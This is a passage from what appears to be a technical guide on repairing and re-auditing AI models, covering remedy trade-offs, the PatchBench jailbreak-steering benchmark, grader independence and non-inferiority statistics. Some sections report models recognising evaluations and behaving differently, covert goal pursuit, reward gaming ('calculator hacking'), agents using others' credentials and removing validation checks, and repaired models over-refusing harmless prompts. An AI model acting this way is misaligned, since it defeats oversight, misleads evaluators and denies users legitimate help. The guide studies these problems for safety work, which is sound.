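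w × 20,000 × [t + (60 − t)(1 − e)] + 10,000,000 × s × (60 − t)

The first term counts the failures that still happen, both before and after the remedy takes effect. The second counts the damage the remedy causes, such as needless refusals or lost improvements.

| Remedy | Days to deploy | Failures removed | Conversations harmed | Total harm, w = 1 | Total harm, w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0% | 1.20 million | 24.0 million |
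| Prompt change | 1 | 60% | 0.1% | 1.08 million | 10.4 million |
| Classifier | 7 | 90% | 0.3% | 1.84 million | 6.5 million |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 95% | 0.02% | 0.69 million | 12.7 million |
| Rollback | 1 | 100% | 0.5% | 2.97 million | 3.35 million |

With equal weights, fine-tuning is best even though the team has to wait a month for it. The classifier and the rollback do more harm than leaving the fault alone. If a failure counts 20 times as much, the ranking of the four remedies reverses, because waiting a month then does far more harm than the rollback's side effects.

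The team can also use two remedies in turn. Suppose that it changes the prompt after one day and replaces that change with fine-tuning after 30. With equal weights, the total harm is

20,000 + 29 × (8,000 + 10,000) + 30 × (1,000 + 2,000) = 632,000

This plan would harm 0.63 million conversations, fewer than any single remedy. But if the team forgets to delete the new prompt text when the fine-tuned model arrives, the text could harm another 10,000 conversations a day for 30 days. That would raise the total to about 0.93 million, more than fine-tuning alone.

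When failures count 20 times as much, the best sequence is to roll back and then release the fine-tuned version, for a total of 2.51 million. The two sequences are equally good when w is 5, so the team doesn't have to agree on a precise weight. It only has to decide whether one failure is worse than five of the conversations the remedies would harm.

### Weak points of the calculation

The inputs are uncertain, and small errors can change the result. The prompt change prevents 12,000 failures a day and harms 10,000 other conversations. If the two are weighted equally, the benefit disappears when the change harms 0.12% of conversations instead of 0.1%. At 0.2%, using the prompt change and then fine-tuning leads to a combined 0.92 million failures and harmed conversations, and the team would have done better to wait for fine-tuning. Teams often don't know the side effects this precisely before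 release, as with Claude Code's length limits.

The team should repeat the calculation with optimistic and pessimistic values for each input. It should also settle the weight before it sees the totals, because otherwise people can choose a weight that favours the remedy they already prefer.

A total across all conversations also doesn't show who bears the harm. A small share of all traffic can be most of one group's requests, as with Fable 5's early biology blocks. The team can calculate separate totals for each affected group and reject any remedy that makes the product nearly useless for one of them.

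Rare disasters are the hardest to include. Suppose the team gives an ordinary failure the same weight as a conversation harmed by the remedy, and a disaster the weight of a million ordinary failures. If one failure in 100,000 leads to a disaster, the average weight of a failure rises from 1 to about 11, which is enough to change the best first step from a prompt change to a rollback. At 20,000 failures a day, a disaster would happen about once every five days, but a test with a few thousand failing conversations would probably contain none.

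A remedy may also remove the common failures and leave the most harmful ones. For instance, the plain instruction against sycophancy helped least when the user sounded certain, and a person in a delusional crisis may sound very certain. A remedy that removes 60% of all failures could therefore prevent far fewer than 60% of the most harmful ones.

If a failure could plausibly kill somebody, the team should immediately apply whatever most reliably stops the dangerous cases, and use the calculation only to choose the later repair. Anthropic plans to respond this way to the most severe jailbreaks, deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms their severity.

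## What should a re-audit test before the remedy is released?

A remedy can fix every prompt in the audit report and still leave the model worse than before. A re-audit therefore repeats the original audit and adds tests for new damage the remedy may have caused.

### Four sets of tests

Take the invented finding from the first section, in which a model refused 24 of 200 harmless chemistry questions and 180 of 200 harmful ones. A re-audit of the repaired model could use these four sets. (The pass criteria are also invented.)

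| Set | Contents | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Original failures | The 24 harmless questions the model refused | Answers at least 22 |
| Held-out variants | New harmless questions, from pharmacists and teachers as well as students | Refuses at most 4% |
| Near neighbours that should not change | Harmful requests in similar words that the old version refused | Still refuses at least 98% |
| Broad suite | Tests of accuracy, sycophancy, privacy and other objectives | No score falls by more than 1 point |

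A re-audit should test the original failures to check whether the remedy fixes what it was meant to fix. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI turned the observed failures into tests and found that improving on those tests also made behaviour safer in production.

Held-out variants matter most when the team has trained on the failing prompts, because a retrained model can pass those prompts without a general repair. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included this check in *Mind the Gaps*, a study of code models that keep using outdated software interfaces. They made each repair using a description of the new interface and one worked solution, then tested it on the same task in different words, without the description. Their method, the best they tested, raised the share of programs that passed from 20.1% to 66.7%, so a third still failed. The researchers explain that a patch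 fitted to one phrasing depends on the internal activity that phrasing produces, so they fitted each patch to four versions of the repair prompt to reduce this dependence.

Near neighbours are prompts that resemble a failing prompt. Those that need the corrected behaviour belong with the held-out variants, and those that need the old behaviour make up the third set. If the model's fault was supporting users who wanted to stop taking a medicine, the third set should include a prompt from a user whose doctor has told them to stop, because a repaired model that argues with this user has a new fault.

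The broad suite should include objectives with no obvious connection to the repair, because repairs can have unexpected side effects, such as the email leaks that Meng and colleagues found after safety defences were applied.

### The same conditions before and after

The team should rerun the old version alongside the new one rather than rely on the figures in the audit report, because scores can change between tests, as GPT-5.2 Instant's did between OpenAI's two tests. Both runs need the same prompts, system prompt, tools, classifiers and effort setting, except where the remedy changes one of these.

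The re-audit also has to use the same grader, with the same version and instructions, because a different judge model can change the failure rate considerably, as it did for Zhang and colleagues.

The team should write down the pass criteria before it sees any results, including the largest loss it will accept on every other objective (the non-inferiority margin). Otherwise people who want to release the remedy can decide afterwards that a 3-point loss is fine. The criteria should apply to each set separately, because in an average over all four, a large gain on the original failures could hide a loss on the neighbours.

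### Repair probability and regression risk

Even within one set, an average score can hide damage. Two conditional probabilities make it visible:

repair probability = P(correct after | wrong before)

regression risk = P(wrong after | correct before)

Suppose that a model answers 800 of 1,000 test prompts correctly and that the team tries two remedies. (The figures are invented.)

| | Remedy A | Remedy B |
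|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers repaired | 100 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Correct answers broken | 20 of 800 | 100 of 800 |
| Repair probability | 50% | 90% |
| Regression risk | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Score after | 88% | 88% |

Both remedies raise the score from 80% to 88%, but B breaks five times as many answers that used to be correct. B might still be the better choice if the repaired failures were dangerous and the new ones are trivial. The team can only judge that by reading the 100 broken answers, which it would have no reason to do if it saw only the score.

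Lee's formula for a model that changes its mind under pressure applies here too, with a as the share of correct answers before the remedy:

change in score = (1 − a) × repair probability − a × regression risk

The more accurate the old version was, the smaller the share of its correct answers a remedy can break without lowering the total score. If the old version was right 98% of the time, a remedy that fixes 90% of its errors still lowers the total score if it breaks more than about 1.8% of the correct answers.

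In *ContextGuard*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured repair probability and regression risk when a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, revised its own answers. Their benchmark has 1,899 long tasks, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets every requirement of its task, 16.6 on average. The first drafts solved 183 tasks. One round of ordinary self-revision solved 74 more, but the total rose only to 199, so the revision must have broken 58 of the tasks already solved. The repair probability was 4% and the regression risk was 32%.

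The researchers' own method has the model list what is already right in its draft and leave those parts alone. It repaired 140 tasks and broke 60. Without the list, the same method repaired 108 and broke 88. These experiments revised single answers and didn't repair a deployed model, but they show that a method can break many tasks and still produce a small net gain.

Random variation can look like both repairs and regressions. If a model answers every prompt in a set correctly 90% of the time and the team runs it twice without changing it, about 10% of the answers that were correct in the first run will be wrong in the second, and about 90% of the wrong ones will be correct. A remedy that had no effect would therefore appear to have a repair probability of 90%. The original failures are especially prone to this effect because they were chosen for the test only after the model had failed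 on them at least once. To measure the effect, the team can run the old version twice and compare the two runs as if one of them came from the remedied version.

Graders also add variation. In Jin and colleagues' study, a judge model's repeated judgments of the same requirement agreed only 88% of the time, so they used the majority of three judgments.

### PatchBench: damage close to the repair

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) studies activation-steering repairs for jailbreaks and includes a test for near neighbours. The researchers began by collecting real failures, because a repair has nothing to fix when the model already refuses a prompt.

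The researchers started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, kept 15,314 after checking them by hand, and ran those on eight open models. WildGuard, a safety classifier, flagged 6,380 answers as harmful. A language model compared these in pairs to rank them by harmfulness, and the researchers read the top 200 for each model and kept 50. This left 400 verified failures, mostly about weapons and cyberattacks.

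Each failure has a set of 30 test prompts. Twenty are harmful, made up of the original prompt and 19 variants, including paraphrases, French and Spanish translations, and misspellings. The other ten are harmless. Five keep the structure of the original request but ask for something innocent, and five use its alarming words in an innocent question. The correction score is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses after the repair, and the preservation score is the share of harmless prompts that it doesn't refuse.

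The team tested four steering methods on four small models, using the 50 failures collected for each model. AST adds the same multiple of a refusal direction to every prompt's vector, as in the earlier formula h + αr. CAST adds it only if the prompt is similar enough to known harmful ones.

AdaSteer pushes the model towards refusal, adds a second push that counteracts the first on harmless prompts, and sets the strength of both for each prompt. AlphaSteer computes its push from the prompt's vector, using a formula designed to give almost zero for typical harmless prompts.

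The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The d' column, which isn't in the paper, applies the formula from the first section, with the correction score as H and the share of harmless neighbours refused as F.

| Method | Correction | Preservation | d' | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 1.41 | 68.28% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 1.14 | 62.09% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 1.44 | 68.21% |
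| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 1.59 | 62.47% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 1.80 | 65.78% |

CAST raised refusals of harmful prompts by 50 points, but preservation fell by 26.3 points, which means that the model now refused more than a quarter of the harmless neighbours. A team that checked only harmful-prompt refusals and MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, would have missed this and released the model, because MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.07 points. That drop was probably small because few exam questions resemble a request for a weapon, so CAST's condition seldom applied to them.

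The d' figures suggest that CAST mostly moved the refusal threshold. The model refused far more prompts similar to its failures, both harmful and harmless, and was hardly better at telling the two apart. AST made it worse at this. AlphaSteer improved it somewhat on Llama and much more on Qwen2.5-3B, where d' rose from 1.95 to 3.01 but the MMLU score fell by almost 5 points.

Near neighbours don't make the broad suite unnecessary. On Mistral-7B, AdaSteer lowered preservation by only 3.2 points but cut MMLU accuracy by nearly 12.

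The two kinds of harmless prompt also reveal different faults. On Llama, AlphaSteer rarely refused harmless prompts because they contained alarming words, but it often refused harmless prompts built like harmful ones. A team that tested only the first kind would have missed most of these mistaken refusals.

WildGuard was used to classify answers as refusals or not. Three people labelled 202 answers to check it, and WildGuard matched their majority label on 92.6%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.841, about as high as among the three people. WildGuard missed 11 of the 78 refusals they identified and wrongly labelled 4 of the other 124 answers as refusals, so the true preservation scores are probably a little lower than the published ones. The researchers argue that this bias affects all methods equally, but 202 answers spread over several models and methods are too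 few to confirm it.

The measured damage also depends on which model generates the neighbours. Mistral Large generated the main set. When GPT-4o generated them instead, the methods kept the same average ranking, but CAST's preservation score on Llama fell from 70.8% to 60.6%. The 26.3-point loss is therefore better evidence that the damage is serious than of its exact size.

The ranking didn't hold on a larger model, Llama-4-Scout, where AlphaSteer preserved the least and AST and CAST the most. PatchBench also covers only jailbreaks, and its preservation score counts any answer that isn't a refusal, even a useless one. A team could adapt the design to sycophancy or brevity, but would need a grader that judges each answer's content.

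### Why the grader should be independent

WildGuard both selected PatchBench's candidate failures and scored the repairs, so any type of harmful answer it can't recognise would be absent from the whole benchmark. The problem is worse when a team also uses the grader to build the remedy. A remedy tuned using the grader may reproduce its mistakes, and the same grader can't detect them afterwards. OpenAI had a version of this problem with GPT-4o, when it used thumbs-up ratings as part of both the training reward and the test.

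In *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, Zhu (2026) shows how to separate the two roles. The study covers image generators edited to stop producing a certain subject, such as nudity. One edited model still produced nudity in 16.2% of images when the prompt asked for it, according to the detector NudeNet. Zhu built a patch using the flagged images and other traces of nudity that the audit found inside the model.

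With the patch, NudeNet flagged none of 1,500 new images. This result alone could not rule out that the model had shifted to nude images that NudeNet misses. A second detector, which was not used to build the patch, flagged 21.8% of the images before the patch and 0.13% (2 of 1,500) after it. The reduction was real, although NudeNet's zero slightly overstated it.

Zhu also kept three separate pools of random seeds, the numbers that determine which image the model produces. Zhu drew the patch's examples from the first pool, tuned the patch on the second, and generated the 1,500 test images from the third. Without a final pool reserved for testing, each adjustment after a disappointing result fits the remedy more closely to the test, which gradually stops being a held-out test.

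The four pass criteria were fixed before the results were known. The nudity patch met all four. A patch meant to stop another model from producing churches cut the rate from 7.1% to 2.1% but missed two criteria. The upper end of the confidence interval was 3.0%, above the 2% limit, and the patch changed unrelated images about twice as much as allowed. Zhu reported both misses and did not change the criteria.

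Another useful control in the study was a dummy patch made from random directions. It cut nudity to 1.4%, so most of the improvement on that model did not depend on information from the audit. On the church model, the random patch raised the rate to 8.8%. A comparable control for a language model would be fine-tuning on the same amount of unrelated data.

For language models, the equivalent of a second detector is a judge model that had no role in the training data, the reward or the tuning. A judge from another developer is better than a newer version of the same one, but the two judges can still miss the same errors. People should therefore read a sample of the answers, especially those on which the judges disagree.

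### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change its behaviour. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. A team that searches the model's output for remarks about tests will therefore miss many cases of evaluation awareness.

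Awareness can make a remedy look effective when it isn't. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises and 10% of those it doesn't, and that the remedy changes neither rate but raises recognition from 20% to 80%. (The figures are invented.) The measured failure rate is

before: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%

after: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

The failure rate in the test has more than halved, but it is still about 10% for users, whose conversations don't look like tests. Fine-tuning on scenarios that resemble the test is an obvious way for this to happen.

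OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found some of this effect when they trained o3 and o4-mini not to pursue goals covertly. Covert actions fell from around 13% to 0.4%. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the models often recognised the tests in their reasoning, and that the researchers showed this recognition itself lowered the rate of covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests.

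Anthropic estimated how much awareness of being tested affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the company used activation steering to suppress internal features related to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. Outside auditors usually can't run this check because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

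Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published a comparison of six models on a test called "Respecting warnings" and in similar real work with Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Success depended on what the model thought the test was about. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so part of the gap may have other causes.

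Some evidence points to a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. The OpenAI result suggests one way to reconcile these findings. Recognising a test may have little effect on average if some guesses about the test improve behaviour and others make it worse.

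A re-audit should record how often each version shows signs of recognising the test. If the rate is similar before and after the remedy, awareness is less likely to explain the improvement. If the rate has risen sharply, the team needs more realistic tests before it can draw a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue any assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

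### Replaying real conversations

The most realistic prompts are those that users have already written. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses them. The company samples recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each off after a user's message. A candidate model then writes the next answer. Automated auditors search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders with fixed instructions count the known kinds. After release, OpenAI applies the same graders to real traffic to see how well the simulation predicted the model's behaviour.

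The researchers compared this method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which come from conversations that earlier models handled badly. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. The challenging prompts did so in 7, which is little better than chance, so a regression on hard cases is a weak guide to what ordinary users will experience. A re-audit still needs hard cases to test for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in normal traffic.

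The replays also produced signs of evaluation awareness at close to the rate in real use, far below the rate in traditional tests.

Predicting exact frequencies was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than a no-change forecast in only 11 of 20 categories. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The forecast from the replays was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than from using conversations with an older model.

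This weakness matters for a re-audit, which mostly checks that other behaviour has stayed the same. A team can reduce the problem by also replaying the same conversations with the old version and comparing the two sets of simulated answers. An error in the environment that affects both versions equally then largely cancels out, but it won't if the remedy changes how the model uses the faulty tool.

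A replay covers only the next answer, so it can't show how a user would respond to a colder or more cautious model, or how the conversation would go ten messages later. But in the researchers' early experiments, longer simulations didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. The sample excluded business customers, outside developers, Codex and conversations with attached files, so a replay of ChatGPT conversations would be a poor test of a repair to a coding agent.

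Agents are difficult to replay because the team has to simulate every file and tool the agent touches. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a model can recognise even a replay of a real conversation if the simulated tools give inconsistent results.

OpenAI also gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour that rarely appears in ordinary traffic. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and removing validation checks that blocked their progress. Such a search can prove that a fault survived the remedy, but not that it is gone. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use.

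Outside auditors cannot access private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts of misbehaviour in ChatGPT were weaker but still informative when based on WildChat, the public collection Anthropic's researchers had used to calibrate their classifiers.

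## How many test cases are needed to tell a regression from noise?

A re-audit gives two scores for each objective, one for the old version and one for the new. The scores usually differ a little even when the remedy did no harm. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1 8B twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Up to 2.8% of answers changed in this way when only the hardware or the software that ran the model was different.

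A team can easily dismiss real damage as noise. OpenAI called two drops for GPT-5.3 Instant statistically weak, but one of them recurred at almost the same size in OpenAI's second test.

### Non-inferiority tests

In an ordinary significance test, the team assumes that the two versions are equally good and rejects that assumption only if the results would be very unlikely under it. A small test rarely produces such results, so a harmful remedy is more likely to pass if the team uses fewer test cases.

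Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 studies that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference.

In a non-inferiority test, the team accepts a remedy only if the data show that any loss in score is smaller than a margin set beforehand. The team calculates a 95% confidence interval for the loss, which is the old version's score minus the new version's, and checks that the whole interval lies below the margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) applies the same rule to medicines. Only the upper end of the interval matters, so the chance of accepting a remedy whose true loss equals the margin is 2.5%.

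The table shows four invented results, with a margin of 2 points and versions that disagree on 10% of the prompts.

| Prompts | Measured loss | 95% interval for the loss | Significant drop | Non-inferior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0 points | −1.4 to 7.4 | No | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 0.5 points | −0.9 to 1.9 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 3.0 points | 1.6 to 4.4 | Yes | Not shown |
| 20,000 | 0.8 points | 0.4 to 1.2 | Yes | Yes |

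The 200-prompt test showed no significant drop, but its result is compatible with a loss of more than 7 points. The 20,000-prompt test showed a real drop that is small enough to accept.

A drop in a score can be statistically significant and still acceptable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how safety scores are affected by scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work into steps or shares it among several copies. Gringras preregistered an acceptable margin of 2 points. One scaffold lowered the average score of six models by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin.

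Averages over several models can hide much larger changes in individual models. On the same sycophancy questions, another scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

### Paired tests and sample size

In a paired test, both versions answer the same prompts. A prompt scores +1 if only the old version answers it correctly, −1 if only the new version does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average score is the new version's loss in accuracy.

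Let q be the share of prompts on which one version is right and the other wrong. If the remedy makes no true difference, the variance of each number is q, and the standard error of the average over n prompts is √(q/n). The confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors above the measured loss. For a harmless remedy to pass 80% of the time, it needs another 0.84 standard errors of room. The margin, m, must therefore be at least 2.80 standard errors wide, which gives

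n = (z_a + z_b)² × q / m²

where z_a is 1.96 and z_b is 0.84. With q = 10% and m = 2 points,

n = 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,960

Testing each version on a different sample of prompts adds noise, because one sample may happen to be harder. For two versions that are each right 90% of the time, 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 replaces q, and each version needs about 3,530 prompts. Pairing saved slightly more on real data. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many prompts as the paired one.

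The number of prompts rises in proportion to q and quadruples when the margin halves:

| Share of disagreements, q | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 390 | 1,570 |
| 10% | 1,960 | 7,850 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 15,700 |

A team can estimate q from a small pilot. For a first guess, it can use the rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) that the paired variance on many tests is close to p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. At 90% accuracy this gives 9%. Wang compared many different models, and two versions of the same model may well disagree less.

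All these figures assume that the remedy does no harm. If it lowers performance by 1 point, only 1 point of the 2-point margin remains, and the team needs about 7,850 prompts instead of 1,960 for the same chance of passing. Standard calculators can also lead to too small a sample. In one of Kotawala's examples, the correct number was 1,028, but three of five common formulas and tools gave 515 once the user applied the usual correction for pairing to their output.

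Sometimes a team can skip most of the grading, because the loss can't exceed the share of prompts on which the two versions answer differently (Balachandran, 2026, *Pay Only for Disagreement*). If a team can show that this share is below 2%, the loss must be below 2 points, whichever version is right. In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed without anyone labelling an answer. The method works for multiple-choice questions and similar tests, but not for open-ended answers that a judge has to score.

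Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping prompts whose result never changes. In ten runs with some added randomness, their model was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of 12,032 questions. The remaining questions still included 1,662 of the 1,864 changes caused by compressing the model. Dropping stable prompts is riskier when testing a remedy than when testing compression, because a remedy may break answers that used to be stable, such as firm refusals of dangerous requests.

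### Repeated answers and related prompts

A team can reduce the noise from varying answers by collecting several answers per prompt and averaging their scores. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates that a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question, and 7.5 points with ten. Even with unlimited answers, the smallest detectable difference under Miller's formula is about 6.6 points, because another set of 198 questions might have favoured the other version.

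For the same reason, running the whole test five times and reporting the spread understates the uncertainty. The spread includes the randomness in the answers but not the luck in the choice of questions. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, just to reduce noise. The team would then be testing behaviour that users don't get.

Paraphrases and translations of one request aren't independent prompts either. If a test has k variants of each request, and the results within a group have a correlation of r, the n prompts are worth only

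n / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent ones. Suppose that a team reaches 1,960 prompts by writing 20 variants of each of 98 requests, and that r is 0.3. The test is then worth only about 290 independent prompts.

Real tests have the same problem. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating questions as independent. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of another test's leaderboard. That test had too few questions to resolve four of the gaps when every question was treated as independent, and six when the questions were grouped by subject.

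*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* treats six paraphrases of a question as one unit and reports the smallest change that each test would detect 80% of the time. With 30 questions about self-interest, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, but 6.5 to 11 points for less consistent models. With 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. A re-audit that reports "no change" should include this figure, since a test that can't detect a 10-point loss gives little reassurance.

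### Errors by the grader

Like a classifier, a grader has a detection rate, T, for real failures and a false positive rate, F, for good answers. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the relation

flagged rate = F + (T − F) × true failure rate

If T and F are the same for both versions, the difference between their flagged rates is (T − F) times the true loss. With T = 80% and F = 5%, a true loss of 2 points appears as 1.5. The team must therefore test against a margin of 1.5 points, which takes about 3,490 prompts if q is still 10%. To estimate T and F, Feng and colleagues have people label a small sample, and they tighten the pass mark to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. The sample needs enough real failures, or the estimate of T will be very rough.

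A poor grader makes a non-inferiority test too easy to pass, because it makes the versions look more alike than they are. The European Medicines Agency warns of the same danger in insensitive drug trials, and describes including a placebo group as the ideal check. A team can do something similar by adding a deliberately damaged version to the re-audit. *A Calibrated Instrument* used models fine-tuned on known proportions of bad medical advice. If the test can't tell the damaged version from the old one, a pass is only weak evidence that the remedy is no worse than the old version.

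Estimates of how much noise graders add depend on which sources of variation they count. In *A Calibrated Instrument*, one grader scored the same answers twice, and the grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also counted the variation between judge models and between wordings of their instructions, and found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been in applications to safety and ideology. Using one grader for both versions removes part of the extra variation Messing counts, but not errors that affect one version more than the other.

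Adding judges may help less than a team expects if the judges make the same errors. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests that nine judges can provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

### Rare failures

When a rare failure never appears in a test, the team can still calculate an upper bound on its rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate, known as the rule of three. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure give a bound of about 0.1%.

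*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for samples larger than 30, and adds that researchers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. With no failures observed in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, but it rises to about 0.125% if the grader catches only 80% of failures. A team can also choose a higher confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out. At 99%, the bound with no observed failures is about 4.6/n, or 0.15% here. If one trial fails, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n.

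A bound of 0.1% may not be reassuring, because it allows up to 10,000 failures a day in a product with 10 million daily conversations. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million conversations, the team would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

A test run with no failures also doesn't prove that the remedy helped. If the old version failed in 0.05% of conversations, it would pass all 3,000 trials about 22% of the time.

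### Many checks at once

Suppose that a remedy does no harm and the team runs 20 independent checks for a drop, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A team that blocks a remedy after any alarm will rarely release one. Teams may also get used to false alarms and ignore a real one. The table compares three policies, assuming 1,960 prompts per check and disagreements on 10% of them.

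| Policy | At least one false alarm | Catches a true 2-point loss on one objective |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every alarm at the 5% level | 64% | 88% |
| Require 0.25% significance (5% divided by 20) | 5% | 50% |
| Repeat each alarm on 1,960 new prompts, act if it recurs | 5% | 77% |

The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of checks, controls false alarms but here misses half of the real 2-point losses. Repeating the checks that raised alarms controls false alarms equally well and misses far fewer real losses, and a harmless remedy needs only one repeat on average. The second round needs new prompts, because otherwise the same unlucky selection could cause both alarms. If the objective involves serious danger, the team should hold the release until the second result is in.

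*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rules for product changes. If a change has to pass every non-inferiority test, the 2.5% level needs no correction for the number of tests, because a change that does unacceptable harm on any one measure still has to pass the test for that measure. But a harmless change can easily fail at least one test. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. Raising that to at least 80% requires a 99% chance of passing each test, which takes about 4,590 prompts per objective instead of 1,960.

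A single combined score avoids the problem of running many tests, but it can hide a regression. In a preliminary run for *A Calibrated Instrument*, harmful fine-tuning worsened the model's answers about self-interest by about 18 points, yet the overall score across seven traits didn't move. Kübler and colleagues found that a pooled test works best when a loss is spread over many benchmarks, and that a test of the largest single drop works best when only one benchmark is affected. A team can run both, and should publish every individual result with its interval, including those that are no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

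Checking the results every day and stopping as soon as they look good raises the chance of error. The team should fix the number of prompts in advance or use intervals designed for continuous checking, as Balachandran does.

### Who should set the margin?

Setting the margin requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, which statistics alone can't supply. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* notes that patients may consider a loss important even if it is smaller than the margin the trial's designer chose. The engineers who built a remedy have an interest in a wide margin, so whoever owns the model's specification should set it instead, after consulting people who would bear the loss, such as doctors and patients for a change to health answers.

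*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement, rather than choosing a round number. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages changing the margin after the trial and rejects a wider margin based on benefits the trial has yet to demonstrate. A team testing a remedy for over-refusal therefore shouldn't loosen the safety margin in anticipation of a large gain in helpfulness. It can weigh safety against helpfulness once it has measured both.

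Different objectives need different margins. On general knowledge, a 2-point drop from 90% to 88% accuracy means 20% more errors. If the model gives dangerous medical advice in 1% of relevant conversations, a 2-point increase would triple that rate. A margin of 0.1 points would be easier to defend there, but the test would need about 39,000 prompts even if the versions' results differ on only 0.5% of them. When a large enough test isn't feasible, the agency advises admitting that the trial can't show non-inferiority rather than picking a margin the trial can meet.

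Small accepted losses can also add up over several releases. If each of five updates lowers the score by 1.5 points, and the test allows a margin of 2 points below the previous version, all five pass but the model ends up 7.5 points worse. Drug researchers call this biocreep. A team can prevent it by also comparing each new version with a fixed older one, using a margin for the total loss.

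## How is a remedy checked after release?

A re-audit uses prompts collected in advance, but a released model also receives prompts that nobody anticipated. Even when Williams and colleagues replayed real ChatGPT conversations, they predicted one fault at about a twentieth of its true frequency. Tests can also overstate a problem. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse on OpenAI's self-harm tests, but apparently not in online use.

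Users also adapt to a remedy. A student who gets a refusal may reword the question or stop asking, and an attacker will keep trying variations. Meanwhile, the developer keeps changing the system prompt, tools and memory feature, so the product running in June may differ a good deal from the one the team tested in March.

### Release in stages

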